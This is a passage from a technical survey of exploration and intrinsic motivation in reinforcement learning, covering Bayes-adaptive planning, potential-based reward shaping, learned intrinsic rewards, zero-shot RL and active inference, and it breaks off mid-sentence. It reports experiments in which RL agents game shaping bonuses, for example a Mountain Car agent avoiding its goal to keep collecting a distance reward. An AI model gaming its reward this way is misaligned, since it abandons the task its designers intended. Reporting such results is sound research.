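The robot gives the button a 0.75 chance of working. After one more success, this estimate would rise to 10/13, or 0.77, and after a failure it would fall to 9/13, or 0.69. Weighted by their probabilities, these two results average exactly 0.75. No Bayesian agent can expect evidence to raise its estimates on average. Evidence increases expected return only if it might change what the agent does.

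Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two levers and three pulls. One lever pays 1 with a known probability of 0.5. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability, and the agent's prior is uniform, so its estimate for this lever is also 0.5. If only one pull is left, the levers are equally good. With two pulls left, trying the unknown lever is better. If it pays, the agent's estimate for it rises to 2/3, so it pulls the same lever again. If it doesn't pay, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the agent switches to the known lever. The expected total is

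$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx 1.083$$

compared with 1 for pulling the known lever twice. The gain comes entirely from the switch, because an agent that always stayed with the unknown lever would also average 1.

With three pulls, the same calculation gives 1.667 for starting with the unknown lever, 1.583 for starting with the known one and exploring later, and 1.5 for always pulling the known one. Garrido-Merchán uses the term "value of information" for the difference of 1/6 between the best plan and never exploring. The calculation includes no bonus for novelty or curiosity, and the agent stops favoring the unknown lever when it has no pulls left in which to use what it learns.

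This also explains why an agent should keep its options open. If the workshop robot could never learn more about its job, it would do best to choose the policy with the highest average payment over the candidate jobs and follow it to the end. Keeping an alternative available increases its expected payment only if the robot might later learn that the alternative is better.

### The caterpillar and the bush

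Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed near a bush. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21 per step. Moving from either plant to the other takes one step and gives a reward of −5. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food source in the area, so there is only a 10% chance that the bush is better. If it is, eating there gives 150 per step, and otherwise it gives nothing. The caterpillar knows all this but has to bite the bush to find out which case it is in. The two possible MDPs have the same action effects and differ only in reward.

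The average reward for eating at the bush is $0.1 \times 150 = 15$, which is less than 21. At a discount factor of 0.95, going to the bush and staying there regardless has an expected return of 280, and staying on the weed has a return of $21/(1-0.95) = 420$. A caterpillar that compared only these fixed plans would never leave. But it can go to the bush, take one bite, and return to the weed if there is no food. The expected return of this plan is

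$$-5 + \gamma\left[\, 0.1 \cdot \frac{150}{1-\gamma} + 0.9\left(0 - 5\gamma + \gamma^2 \frac{21}{1-\gamma}\right) \right]$$

The $-5$ is the penalty for the trip. The first term in the square brackets covers the case where the caterpillar finds food and stays. The second covers the case where it bites and finds no food, then returns and eats the weed from then on. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the total is 600, so the caterpillar should go.

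Lidayan and colleagues work out only this case and say that the caterpillar should stay if the discount factor is small enough. Setting the expression equal to $21/(1-\gamma)$ and simplifying gives

$$23.4\gamma^3 - 4.5\gamma^2 + 20\gamma - 26 = 0$$

which has one solution between 0 and 1, at $\gamma \approx 0.815$. Above this, exploring is better, and below it, the caterpillar should stay where it is. The last column of the table shows how likely the better bush would have to be for the two plans to have equal value.

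| Discount factor | Stay on the weed | Try the bush | Break-even chance of a better bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 | 13.6 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 105 | 100.5 | 10.8% |
| 0.9 | 210 | 264 | 5.5% |
| 0.95 | 420 | 600 | 2.8% |

The discount factor matters so much because the losses from a failed trip come early, while the benefits of a successful one continue forever. A failed trip takes three steps, during which the caterpillar misses three meals and incurs a penalty of 5 twice. The total loss is 59 at a discount factor of 0.8 and 69 at 0.95. A successful trip is worth more than staying, by 490 at 0.8 and by 2,425 at 0.95.

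At a discount factor of 0.8, the caterpillar therefore eats the weed. This tells it nothing new about the bush, so it faces the same decision at every step and never leaves. One caterpillar in ten spends its life next to a much better plant without finding out. The policy is still Bayes-optimal, which means only that no other policy has a higher expected return under the prior. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) likewise describes the BAMDP's optimal actions as best relative to the agent's prior belief.

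In many problems, the Bayes-optimal agent falls behind an agent that already knows the best policy only at first. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent that has to explore typically earns less early on than one with this knowledge. The caterpillar example shows that the gap can be permanent. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a similar result for an algorithm that performs almost as well as the Bayes-optimal policy on all but a limited number of steps. In some environments, the algorithm may never find the policy that is actually best.

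Whether this is a defect depends on what the designer wants. In a large population of caterpillars with a discount factor of 0.8, those that stay on the weed do better by an average of 4.5 each. But if the designer wants an agent that eventually finds the best policy in every possible world, maximizing expected discounted return doesn't guarantee it. The workshop robot could likewise keep clearing the bench for a small but steady reward and never try a job that its owner values much more.

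### Information and opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a BAMDP state into two parts:

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial history, before the agent has learned anything. The value of opportunity is the expected return from the physical state $s$ given only the prior. It is high near a goal whose location the agent already knows, and low near the edge of an icy cliff. The value of information is the change in expected return due to what the agent has learned. Searching an empty part of a maze has positive value of information because it leaves a smaller area to search. Facts that cannot help the agent get more reward have no value of information.

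For the caterpillar, at a discount factor of 0.95, being at the bush without having tasted it is worth 637. If a bite reveals food, being there is worth 3,000, so the information is worth 2,363. If the bite reveals no food, being there is worth only 394, so the information is worth -243. The caterpillar is still better off knowing, since it would otherwise waste time at an empty bush. The value is negative because the definition compares the agent's new prospects with its earlier ones, so bad news counts as a loss even if the agent makes good use of it. Averaged over both results, the information is worth about 18. This is much less than the 180 that the caterpillar gains by exploring instead of staying on the weed, because the value of opportunity already includes the option to take a bite later.

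Lidayan and colleagues use this split to explain what intrinsic rewards are for. Many common learning algorithms act as if their current beliefs would never change, so they underestimate the value of information, like the caterpillar that considers only fixed plans. They may also misjudge physical states because they start without knowledge that the designer has. A well-chosen bonus can correct either mistake. In their account, novelty bonuses, prediction-error bonuses and information gain all compensate for undervalued information. Rewards for getting closer to a goal compensate for undervalued opportunity, and penalties for surprise keep an agent away from states it wrongly thinks are safe.

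A correction helps only if it matches the mistake, which depends on the environment. A penalty for surprise can teach a driverless taxi to keep away from erratic drivers. But if the changing advertisements in Times Square also count as surprises, the taxi will detour around a safe place. Prediction-error bonuses can cause the opposite problem, where the agent stops to watch a noisy television because it can't predict what will appear.

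Lidayan and colleagues interpret empowerment as a mixture of the two corrections. The mutual information between an action and its result is equal to

$$I(s'; a \mid s) = H(a \mid s) - H(a \mid s, s')$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term rewards the agent for varying its actions, which helps it gather information. The second penalizes states where the results no longer reveal which action the agent took, such as being caught by a predator. This explains a 2015 result in which agents that maximised empowerment barricaded themselves against predators or flowing lava, even if this meant staying in a tiny corner. An agent that only looked for the most central place in the room would not do this.

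On this interpretation, empowerment is a rough estimate of value that works well where control and survival lead to reward, which makes it less fundamental than its supporters want it to be. A supporter could reply that this covers most environments anyone cares about. But a Bayesian designer would still want to know how common such environments are under the prior, and would expect a more specific correction to do better where the designer knows more.

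### Bonuses that cannot displace the real reward

A bonus can speed up learning and still do harm if the agent ends up pursuing the bonus instead of the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to prevent this in 1999. The designer chooses a *potential* $\phi(s)$, a number that indicates how promising each state is, and rewards only changes in it. Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the agent's whole history, so that it can also reflect what the agent has learned:

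$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

Suppose that the potential is the number of drawers the robot has opened so far and $\gamma = 0.9$. When the robot opens its first drawer, the potential rises from 0 to 1, and the robot receives a bonus of 0.9. If it opens no more drawers, it receives $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$ at every later step. The discounted sum of these small penalties is exactly $-0.9$, which cancels the bonus. In general, all the potentials in the sum cancel except the initial one:

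$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\phi(h_{t+1}) - \phi(h_t)\right] = -\phi(h_0)$$

Every policy receives the same total bonus, so it cannot change which policy is best. The bonus can still help a learner that hasn't worked out the long-run consequences of its actions, because it rewards promising steps immediately.

Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus of this form guarantees, in every BAMDP, that the best learning strategy for the combined reward is also the best for the real one. They also prove that a bonus of any other form breaks this guarantee in some environment. The theorem applies to meta-reinforcement learning, where an outer learner trains an inner agent on many sampled tasks. Only the outer learner receives the bonus, so the inner agent does not treat it as evidence about the task.

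The cancellation also requires the discounted potential to shrink to zero over time. If an episode ends after $N$ steps, a term $\gamma^N \phi(h_N)$ is left over, and the agent could gain by ending in a state with high potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the standard solution of setting the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes another conversion for intrinsic rewards, which waits until the last step and then subtracts everything the agent has accumulated. Lidayan and colleagues object that such cancellation is wrong for potentials that measure information, because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next.

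For ordinary reinforcement learning, they therefore prove instead that the potential may carry over between episodes if it never decreases and has an upper limit. The number of different drawers the robot has opened meets both conditions. Eventually such a potential can rise almost no further, so it can give no policy more than a tiny advantage. From then on, any policy that maximises the combined reward is also close to optimal for the real reward. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If one ends early, the agent has to receive the remaining bonuses and penalties at once.

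In one experiment, the outer learner trained agents to play a game with two levers and ten pulls. One lever gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, assigned at random. Without a bonus, the agents at first switched levers too often and only gradually stopped. Lidayan and colleagues then added a bonus whose potential was the number of times an agent had pulled the first lever that gave a reward. With this bonus, the agents learned to exploit sooner and still reached the best strategy.

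Agents given the same number directly as a bonus never reached it. If the bad lever happened to give a reward first, they kept pulling it. By Bayes' rule, the first reward raises the probability that the lever is the good one from 0.5 to 0.9, but one failure brings it back to 0.5 and a second lowers it to 0.1, so the agent should then switch.

Another experiment used Mountain Car, in which a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The car loses one point per step until it reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of encouraging it to climb, with ten training runs for each:

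- A direct reward for distance from the bottom of the valley made the car climb higher early on. In the end, it avoided the flag so that it could keep collecting the reward.
- When they used the current distance as a potential, the bonus did not corrupt the final policy but did not speed up learning either. This may be because the car received a penalty every time it rolled back down, which it has to do to gain momentum.
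- When they used a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far, the car learned to reach the flag sooner and did not exploit the bonus. Rolling back does not lower a record.

The first two results show that a bonus can fail by corrupting the goal or by not helping, and the theorems rule out only corrupting the goal. A useful potential still depends on the designer knowing what counts as progress, in this case height on either slope. Both environments are also small and provided a real reward throughout training.

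A robot that doesn't know its job cannot rely on such a bonus alone. Without another reward, every policy would have a total of $-\phi(h_0)$, so the robot would have no reason to prefer one to another. On the Bayesian view, its reason to act has to come from the prior over rewards. If the prior makes sorting bolts and spinning on the spot equally promising, and the robot expects no evidence to distinguish them, Bayes-optimality permits either.

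## The view that the expected tasks should shape the agent in advance

A designer who knows roughly what owners want from a robot, and that few want it to spin on the spot, can use that knowledge before the robot reaches the workshop. The designer chooses a distribution over tasks and trains the robot on samples from it, which leaves the robot less to work out for itself. The Bayesian view also needs a prior over tasks, but there the robot reasons with it throughout its life, whereas here most of that reasoning happens before the first trial.

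Some researchers put the designer's knowledge into an intrinsic reward, which the robot then learns from like any other reward. Others prepare a large family of policies, so the robot only has to pick one when it finds out what the task is.

### Choosing a reward for a limited learner

Animals find food and play rewarding, although evolution selects only for reproductive success. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turn this observation into a design problem. A *fitness function* $F$ scores an agent's whole life, and a distribution $P$ describes the environments the agent might be born into. The optimal reward is the one that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness when the learner pursues that reward:

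$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, M \rangle}\left[F(h)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards under consideration, $M$ is an environment, and $h$ is the life history that results when learner $A$ pursues reward $r$ in $M$. The set has to include the reward that equals the agent's fitness gains as they occur, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that one. It may do better, because the learner is not perfect.

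In one of their experiments, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always contains food. After opening a box, the agent has one step to eat before the food escapes, and an open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of meals. In one version, however, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and there is no food for the first 10,000.

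Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. The best one rewarded eating, but it also penalized opening a box less than the other things a hungry agent could do. The agent therefore played with the boxes during the first half of its life, and had already learned how to reach them when food appeared. It then ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both. With the best function that rewarded only eating, the agent mostly waited beside one box until the box closed. Some other reward functions made the agent open boxes even more often, but it did not stop to eat.

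An agent would need only the reward for eating if it had enough time, an unchanging world, and a learning method sure to find the best policy. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic reward is to compensate for the learner's limits, such as a short life. This is why they do not use the potential-based bonuses that Lidayan and colleagues studied. The influence of those bonuses fades as the agent learns, so a bonus for opening boxes could wear off before the food arrived. The optimal reward therefore depends on both the learner and the distribution of environments, and a robot with a longer life or a better memory might need a different reward.

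### Learning the reward from many lifetimes

An exhaustive search is only practical for very simple rewards. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced it with a gradient method. They define a lifetime as many episodes of the same task and use the total task reward over a lifetime as the fitness. A neural network with weights $\eta$ computes the intrinsic reward, and the method adjusts the weights to increase

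$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\, \mathcal{T}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1} \right]$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $\mathcal{T}$ is a randomly drawn task and $\theta_0$ is a random initial policy. Within each lifetime, the agent updates its policy to get more of the intrinsic reward. Each update is a differentiable function of that reward, so the method can calculate how a small change in $\eta$ would have changed the policy, and how this would have changed the task reward. Following the effect through thousands of updates is infeasible. Zheng and colleagues therefore follow it through a limited number and train a second network to predict the return from the rest of the lifetime. Only the reward network carries over to the next lifetime, where a new agent starts from scratch.

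One of their test worlds contains three objects. Their values are drawn at random for each lifetime and then stay fixed, with A between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. A visit to A is worth 0 on average and a visit to C is worth 0.25, so an agent that considered only the next episode would choose C. But A is better than C in 37.5% of lifetimes. An agent that has tried both can keep returning to the better one, which is worth 0.40 on average. Trying A once instead of C loses 0.25 on average, but knowing A's value adds about 0.15 to every later episode, which makes up the loss within two episodes.

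Agents using the learned reward came close to the best possible strategy. In one lifetime, A was worth 0.2, B was worth −0.5 and C was worth 0.1. The learned reward favoured A in the first episode, C in the second, and A again in the third. If the agent tried C first, the reward favoured A next. The reward discouraged visits to B throughout, because B had not been worth visiting in any training lifetime.

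Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward with standard exploration bonuses in another world, where an invisible goal stays in one place for 200 episodes. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and then favoured only the goal. A bonus based on visit counts and a curiosity bonus based on prediction errors both kept drawing the agent elsewhere. The learned reward had an advantage because it was learned over many lifetimes with exactly one goal each, while the bonuses carried over nothing from earlier lifetimes. But shaping the agent in advance is meant to provide this advantage, by using the designer's knowledge of the tasks to determine when the agent stops exploring.

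The learned reward can also exploit predictable timing. In a version where objects A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the reward began to penalise the agent's currently preferred object a few episodes before each swap. The agent became less committed to that object and adapted faster when the values changed.

Training a policy across lifetimes can work even better than training a reward. Zheng and colleagues tested RL², a method that trains a network to act well over a whole lifetime and is often treated as an approximation to Bayesian planning. It outperformed the learned reward under the original conditions. But when the researchers reversed the meanings of left and right and of up and down, RL² did poorly, while the learned reward still helped new agents to learn. The learned reward depends on where an agent goes, not on which commands take it there. It also worked for agents with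 extra diagonal moves and for agents with a different learning algorithm. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives a related gradient update that can train intrinsic rewards for any type of reinforcement learning agent.

Zheng and colleagues' network takes the agent's whole history as input, including the task rewards so far, so it depends more on the task than novelty or empowerment does. In the workshop, it could direct the robot towards jobs that owners often want, but it could not identify which of them this owner wants until the owner paid for something or refused to.

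### Preparing policies for jobs not yet named

In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, an agent first practises without any task reward, then receives a reward function and has to act well without further learning. It converts the reward function into a short list of numbers, the task code $z$, and follows the policy $\pi_z$ that it has already prepared for that code. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a 2023 result in which such policies performed about 80% as well as those from leading methods trained fully on each task.

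The usual code is a set of weights. Suppose the workshop robot describes each state by two features, the number of sorted bolts in the tray and the area of clear bench. The code (1, 0) then stands for sorting, (0, 1) for clearing the bench, and (1, 1) for a job that values both. Given the rewards of some sample states, the robot finds the weights that fit them best. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the resulting policy is optimal if the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features. But no weighting of these two features can represent a reward for arranging the bolts in the shape of a star.

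Researchers judge these methods by their average return over a set of test tasks, but *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the distribution of those tasks is unknown during training. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proposes choosing a prior $\beta$ over reward functions and minimising the corresponding loss:

$$\ell_\beta(\Phi, \pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[ V_r^{\pi_{\Phi(r)}}(s_0) \right]$$

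$\Phi$ maps a reward function $r$ to a code, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $V$ is the expected return. With unlimited memory, the agent could prepare an optimal policy for every reward function. With a short code, it must use one policy for many reward functions, so the hard part is deciding which reward functions should share a policy.

Ollivier wants priors that assume as little as possible about the tasks, and considers three kinds:

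- With *white noise*, the reward in each state is independent of the reward in every other state. One arrangement of bolts may be worth a lot and an almost identical one nothing.
- A *smooth* prior makes similar rewards likely for states that are one step apart. Its density is proportional to $\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(s_t) - r(s_{t+1}))^2 + \alpha\, r(s_t)^2\right]\right)$, where the average is over recorded steps and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. Ollivier calls this a Dirichlet prior, but it is unrelated to the Dirichlet distribution for action effects.
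- A *sparse* prior puts reward on one random state, or on a few with random weights, and none elsewhere.

Ollivier shows how to reduce the loss by gradient descent for each of these priors. The loss for a mixture of priors is the weighted average of their separate losses, so an agent can train for a mixture by alternating between them.

### Why the prepared policies do not hedge

Suppose that several reward functions have the same code. One might expect the best policy for that code to be cautious, because it has to serve all of them. Ollivier proves that it isn't. For a fixed policy, expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states, where the weight $d_\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state $s$. The weights depend on the policy and not on the reward, so averaging over all the reward functions with code $z$ gives

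$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_r^{\pi} \mid z\right] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d_\pi(s)\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(s) \mid z\right]$$

This is the return of the same policy on the mean reward function. The best policy for a code is therefore the one that is optimal for the mean reward given that code.

For example, suppose the robot has ten trays to deliver and one code covers two jobs. In the first job, which has probability 0.6, the owner pays 1 for each tray on the left shelf. In the second, which has probability 0.4, the owner pays 1 for each tray on the right shelf. The mean reward per tray is 0.6 for the left shelf and 0.4 for the right, so the prepared policy puts every tray on the left and earns 6 on average. Dividing the trays equally would earn 5. But a robot that put one tray on the left and switched shelves if no payment came would earn 10 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4, an average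 of 9.6.

The prepared policy cannot respond to a missing reward because it reads only the code and the physical state, and a missing reward changes neither. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the missing reward would be part of the history and could change the robot's next action. Ollivier states that zero-shot methods suit cases where the agent knows the reward function fully before it acts, and that in other cases training across many tasks to learn from rewards is probably better. A robot whose owner has not named a job therefore falls outside the method's intended use. Under the white-noise prior, its mean reward would be zero in every state, so every policy would be equally good.

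The choice of prior can also affect what the agent learns to notice. Ollivier considers a code with one number, in a world where the agent can go to any state and stay there. For both white noise and the smooth prior, the best code compares the rewards of just two states, and the agent goes to the better one. The smooth prior affects only which two states the agent compares, favouring states that are far apart. If rewards were independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this strategy would earn 0.56 per step on average, while the best of 100 states would offer 2.5.

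Ollivier regards such narrow features as undesirable, even though they are optimal for the loss. He takes them as a sign that these priors differ from the tasks people care about. One remedy is to mix in sparse rewards, because features must cover the whole environment to represent a goal that could be anywhere, though Ollivier leaves open how much this would help. Another is to penalise policies whose returns vary a lot between reward functions.

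### Preparing for the worst reward

A designer who distrusts every prior could instead try to limit the damage from the worst possible reward function. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studies agents much like those of Ji and colleagues, which learn skills without a reward by maximising the mutual information between the skill and the states it visits.

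A policy can be represented by the share of time it spends in each state. In a world with $|S|$ states, this gives a point with $|S|$ coordinates, and the points that policies can reach form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. If the reward depends only on the state, return is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so at least one corner is optimal. Each corner is also optimal for some reward. An agent with a policy for every corner would therefore have an optimal policy for any reward of this kind.

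Skills that maximise mutual information lie at corners of the polytope, but there are far too few to cover every corner. Each skill in use must have the same Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the average of all the skills. Every extra skill adds another condition on that average, so, except in special arrangements, the number of distinct skills cannot exceed $|S|$. The polytope can have as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are at most 10 skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. An agent that only picks its best skill will therefore do worse than it could on many rewards.

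The average of the skills is more useful. Suppose that an agent starts from a distribution $\rho$ over states, an adversary then chooses the reward, and the agent moves to a new distribution $\rho^*$. Eysenbach and colleagues charge the agent for its regret, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible, and for the distance it has moved:

$$\min_{\rho}\, \max_{r}\, \min_{\rho^*} \left[\, \text{regret}(\rho^*, r) + D_{\text{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho) \,\right] = \max_{p(z)} I(s; z)$$

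The starting distribution that minimises this worst case is the average state distribution of the skills. Maximising mutual information pushes the skills apart, but it also places their average as close as possible to the farthest policy. If the agent could spend all its time in any one of three states, there would be three skills, and their average would give each state a probability of 1/3. The farthest policy would be $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, away. If the agent instead began with 98% of its time in one state and 1% in each of the others, the farthest policy would be 6.64 bits away.

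This guarantee needs no prior over rewards, but it makes the strong assumption that the agent can move directly from one distribution over states to another in a single exact step. It also leaves out how the agent collects the data to do so. Real agents adjust the parameters of a policy, and a small change in how much time the agent spends in each state may require a large change in those parameters. Eysenbach and colleagues describe their model of adaptation as idealised and somewhat unrealistic. Preparing for the worst case also ignores useful knowledge about which tasks are likely. If most owners want their bolts sorted, a robot that prepares equally for every possible reward will usually be less ready than it could have been.

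### When the tasks are not the expected ones

A reward or policy fitted to one set of tasks may fail on others. If object B were valuable in some new world, an agent with the reward learned by Zheng and colleagues would have no reason to find out. A Bayesian agent certain that B could never be worth more than 0 would have the same problem, so the weakness is not unique to advance preparation. The approaches differ more on tasks the designer thought unlikely but possible. A Bayesian agent can build up evidence for an unlikely task over its life, while a prepared agent can adapt only in ways that its training rewarded. Zhou and colleagues note that weights learned across tasks can even harm adaptation to a task outside the training distribution.

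Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested how well a fitted reward carries over to a new task. The agents solved puzzles with keys, doors and boxes on a grid. They received the task reward plus an intrinsic reward for four events: seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing something. Twelve numbers set the strength of each reward and how quickly it became available again. An adaptive search and a random search each chose the numbers that worked best on two training puzzles, and Metoyer tried both sets of numbers on a third puzzle. The table gives the average success rate over training, with 20 runs for each entry.

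| Intrinsic reward | DoorKey (used in search) | UnlockPickup (used in search) | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| From random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| From adaptive search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

Both searches found rewards that helped on the new puzzle, which supports the idea that tasks share useful structure. But the two rewards performed clearly differently on that puzzle, even though they were statistically indistinguishable on each training puzzle. Good results on the expected tasks were therefore not enough to predict how well a reward would transfer. The hand-designed reward also gave credit for exploring, but on the new puzzle it gave credit for picking up only keys and opening only the locked door. Agents with this reward learned the puzzle reliably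 in all 20 runs, compared with 4 for the better searched reward. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the searched reward gave credit only for the first door and so did not help with the locked one.

Metoyer also retrained agents on DoorKey with an extra action, absent from the searches, that collected the whole intrinsic reward at once. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than with no intrinsic reward. A search can reject a reward for being easy to exploit only if the exploit exists in the environments it uses. Adding known exploits to those environments would help, but the designer would have to think of them first. The evidence on transfer comes from only one new puzzle in a small grid world, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

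### Learning which tasks to prepare for

An alternative to guessing the task distribution is to learn it. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, do this for zero-shot agents that learn from recorded behaviour. Such agents usually practise on task codes drawn uniformly from all directions in the space of features. Bendib and colleagues show that most of these tasks teach the agent very little, because nearly everything it can do earns about the same return. For a code with $d$ numbers, the variance in return between policies, averaged over tasks, is

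$$\frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ measure how much the agent's possible behaviours differ in each independent direction. If the behaviours differ in only a few directions, the sum hardly grows as the code gets longer. Going from 50 numbers to 1,000 would then cut the variance to about a twentieth, and noise in training could hide what remains.

The method takes random stretches of the recordings and adds up the features of the states in each one, giving later states less weight. This sum, scaled to length 1, is the task code under which that stretch scores highest. The method then fits a probability distribution to many of these codes and draws the practice tasks from it. For example, the robot might practise a task derived from a recording in which it happened to gather bolts.

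The new method improved performance by 20% on average on simulated bodies that had to walk, run, jump or flip. It beat uniform sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons and roughly matched it in the other two. With codes of 750 or more numbers, agents that practised on uniformly sampled tasks almost failed on two of the three bodies, while the new method remained fairly stable. Broadening practice by mixing uniformly sampled tasks back in made almost every version worse.

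However, the recordings show what a body can do but not what people want it to do. The two matched well in these tests because the test tasks were ordinary movements that exploratory recordings are likely to include. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that the learned distribution may under-represent feasible behaviour that is rare in the data. If the workshop robot had seldom opened the drawer during its recordings, it would practise few tasks involving the drawer, even if most owners bought it to fetch things from drawers.

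*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) adapts the practice tasks differently, by predicting how difficult each will be and choosing those that should improve the policy most. It draws them from a distribution the designer has already specified. Better sampling can make training on that distribution more efficient, but it cannot reveal that owners want something the distribution leaves out.

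## The view that an agent should learn its own preferences

Even when a designer chooses practice tasks well, someone other than the robot has decided what counts as a good outcome. On a rival view, the robot should learn its own preferences by observing what usually happens to it in the workshop and coming to prefer more of the same. Most work on this view belongs to *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring its observations into line with the ones it expects. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) argue in *Active inference* that whether an outcome is rewarding depends on the agent, not its environment. Two robots in the same workshop could then have different goals without either being mistaken.

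### A goal in the form of a forecast

An active inference agent has a probability model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations, and it updates its beliefs about those states by approximate Bayesian inference. Its goal is also a probability distribution. The *preference distribution* $\tilde{P}(o)$ gives a high probability to observations that the agent prefers and a low one to those it avoids. The agent then chooses actions with a low *expected free energy*. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives its most common form for a sequence of actions $a$:

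$$G(a) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\left[\ln \tilde{P}(o)\right]}_{\text{preference}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q(s \mid o, a)\,\|\,Q(s \mid a)\big)\right]}_{\text{information}}$$

$Q$ stands for the agent's own predictions and $s$ for the hidden states. The preference term is large when the agent expects observations it prefers. The information term is large when it expects its observations to change its beliefs about the hidden states. Both terms have a minus sign, so a plan scores well if it leads to preferred observations, informative ones, or both.

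A designer who already has a reward function $r$ can convert it into preferences:

$$\tilde{P}(o) = \frac{e^{r(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{r(o')}}, \qquad \ln \tilde{P}(o) = r(o) - \text{constant}$$

Each extra unit of reward makes an observation $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable under the preference distribution. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, but multiplying the rewards can change what the agent does. Suppose a robot can choose between two actions. The first earns a payment with probability 0.6 but provides no information. The second earns it with probability 0.4 and shows whether a drawer is full or empty, which the robot had considered equally likely. This information is worth $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If the payment has a reward of 2, the first action's higher chance of payment is worth $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$, which is less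 than 0.69, so the robot looks in the drawer. If the payment has a reward of 4, the higher chance is worth 0.8, so the robot chooses the first action.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, doubling every reward never changes which policy is best. Sajid and colleagues say one advantage of active inference is that it needs no separate setting to balance reward against exploration, though they add that the sharpness of the agent's priors plays a similar role. In the drawer example, the designer still sets the balance by choosing the size of the rewards.

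The information term also differs from the Bayesian value of information, because it rewards the robot for learning about the drawer even if nothing in the drawer could affect its later choices. Wei explains that such a term can still help because an agent that minimises expected free energy in the standard way plans as if it will never update its beliefs, and so undervalues observations. The information term partly corrects this, much as exploration bonuses do in Lidayan and colleagues' account. The term can also distract the agent from task reward.

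*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves that standard active inference can choose reward-maximising actions only when it plans one step ahead. A recursive version called sophisticated inference can do so over any finite number of steps. These results assume that the agent knows the reward function and the effects of its actions, so they do not cover a robot that has yet to learn either.

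### Seeking the likeliest outcome or matching the whole distribution

Suppose a robot's preference distribution gives sorted bolts a probability of 0.7 and a clear bench 0.3. It could sort bolts every day, or on 70% of days. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, show that these policies come from different objectives. An *evidence objective* maximises the average log-probability of what the agent observes, $\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}[\ln \tilde{P}(o)]$. Sorting every day is then best. A *divergence objective* minimises the mismatch between the predicted and preferred distributions:

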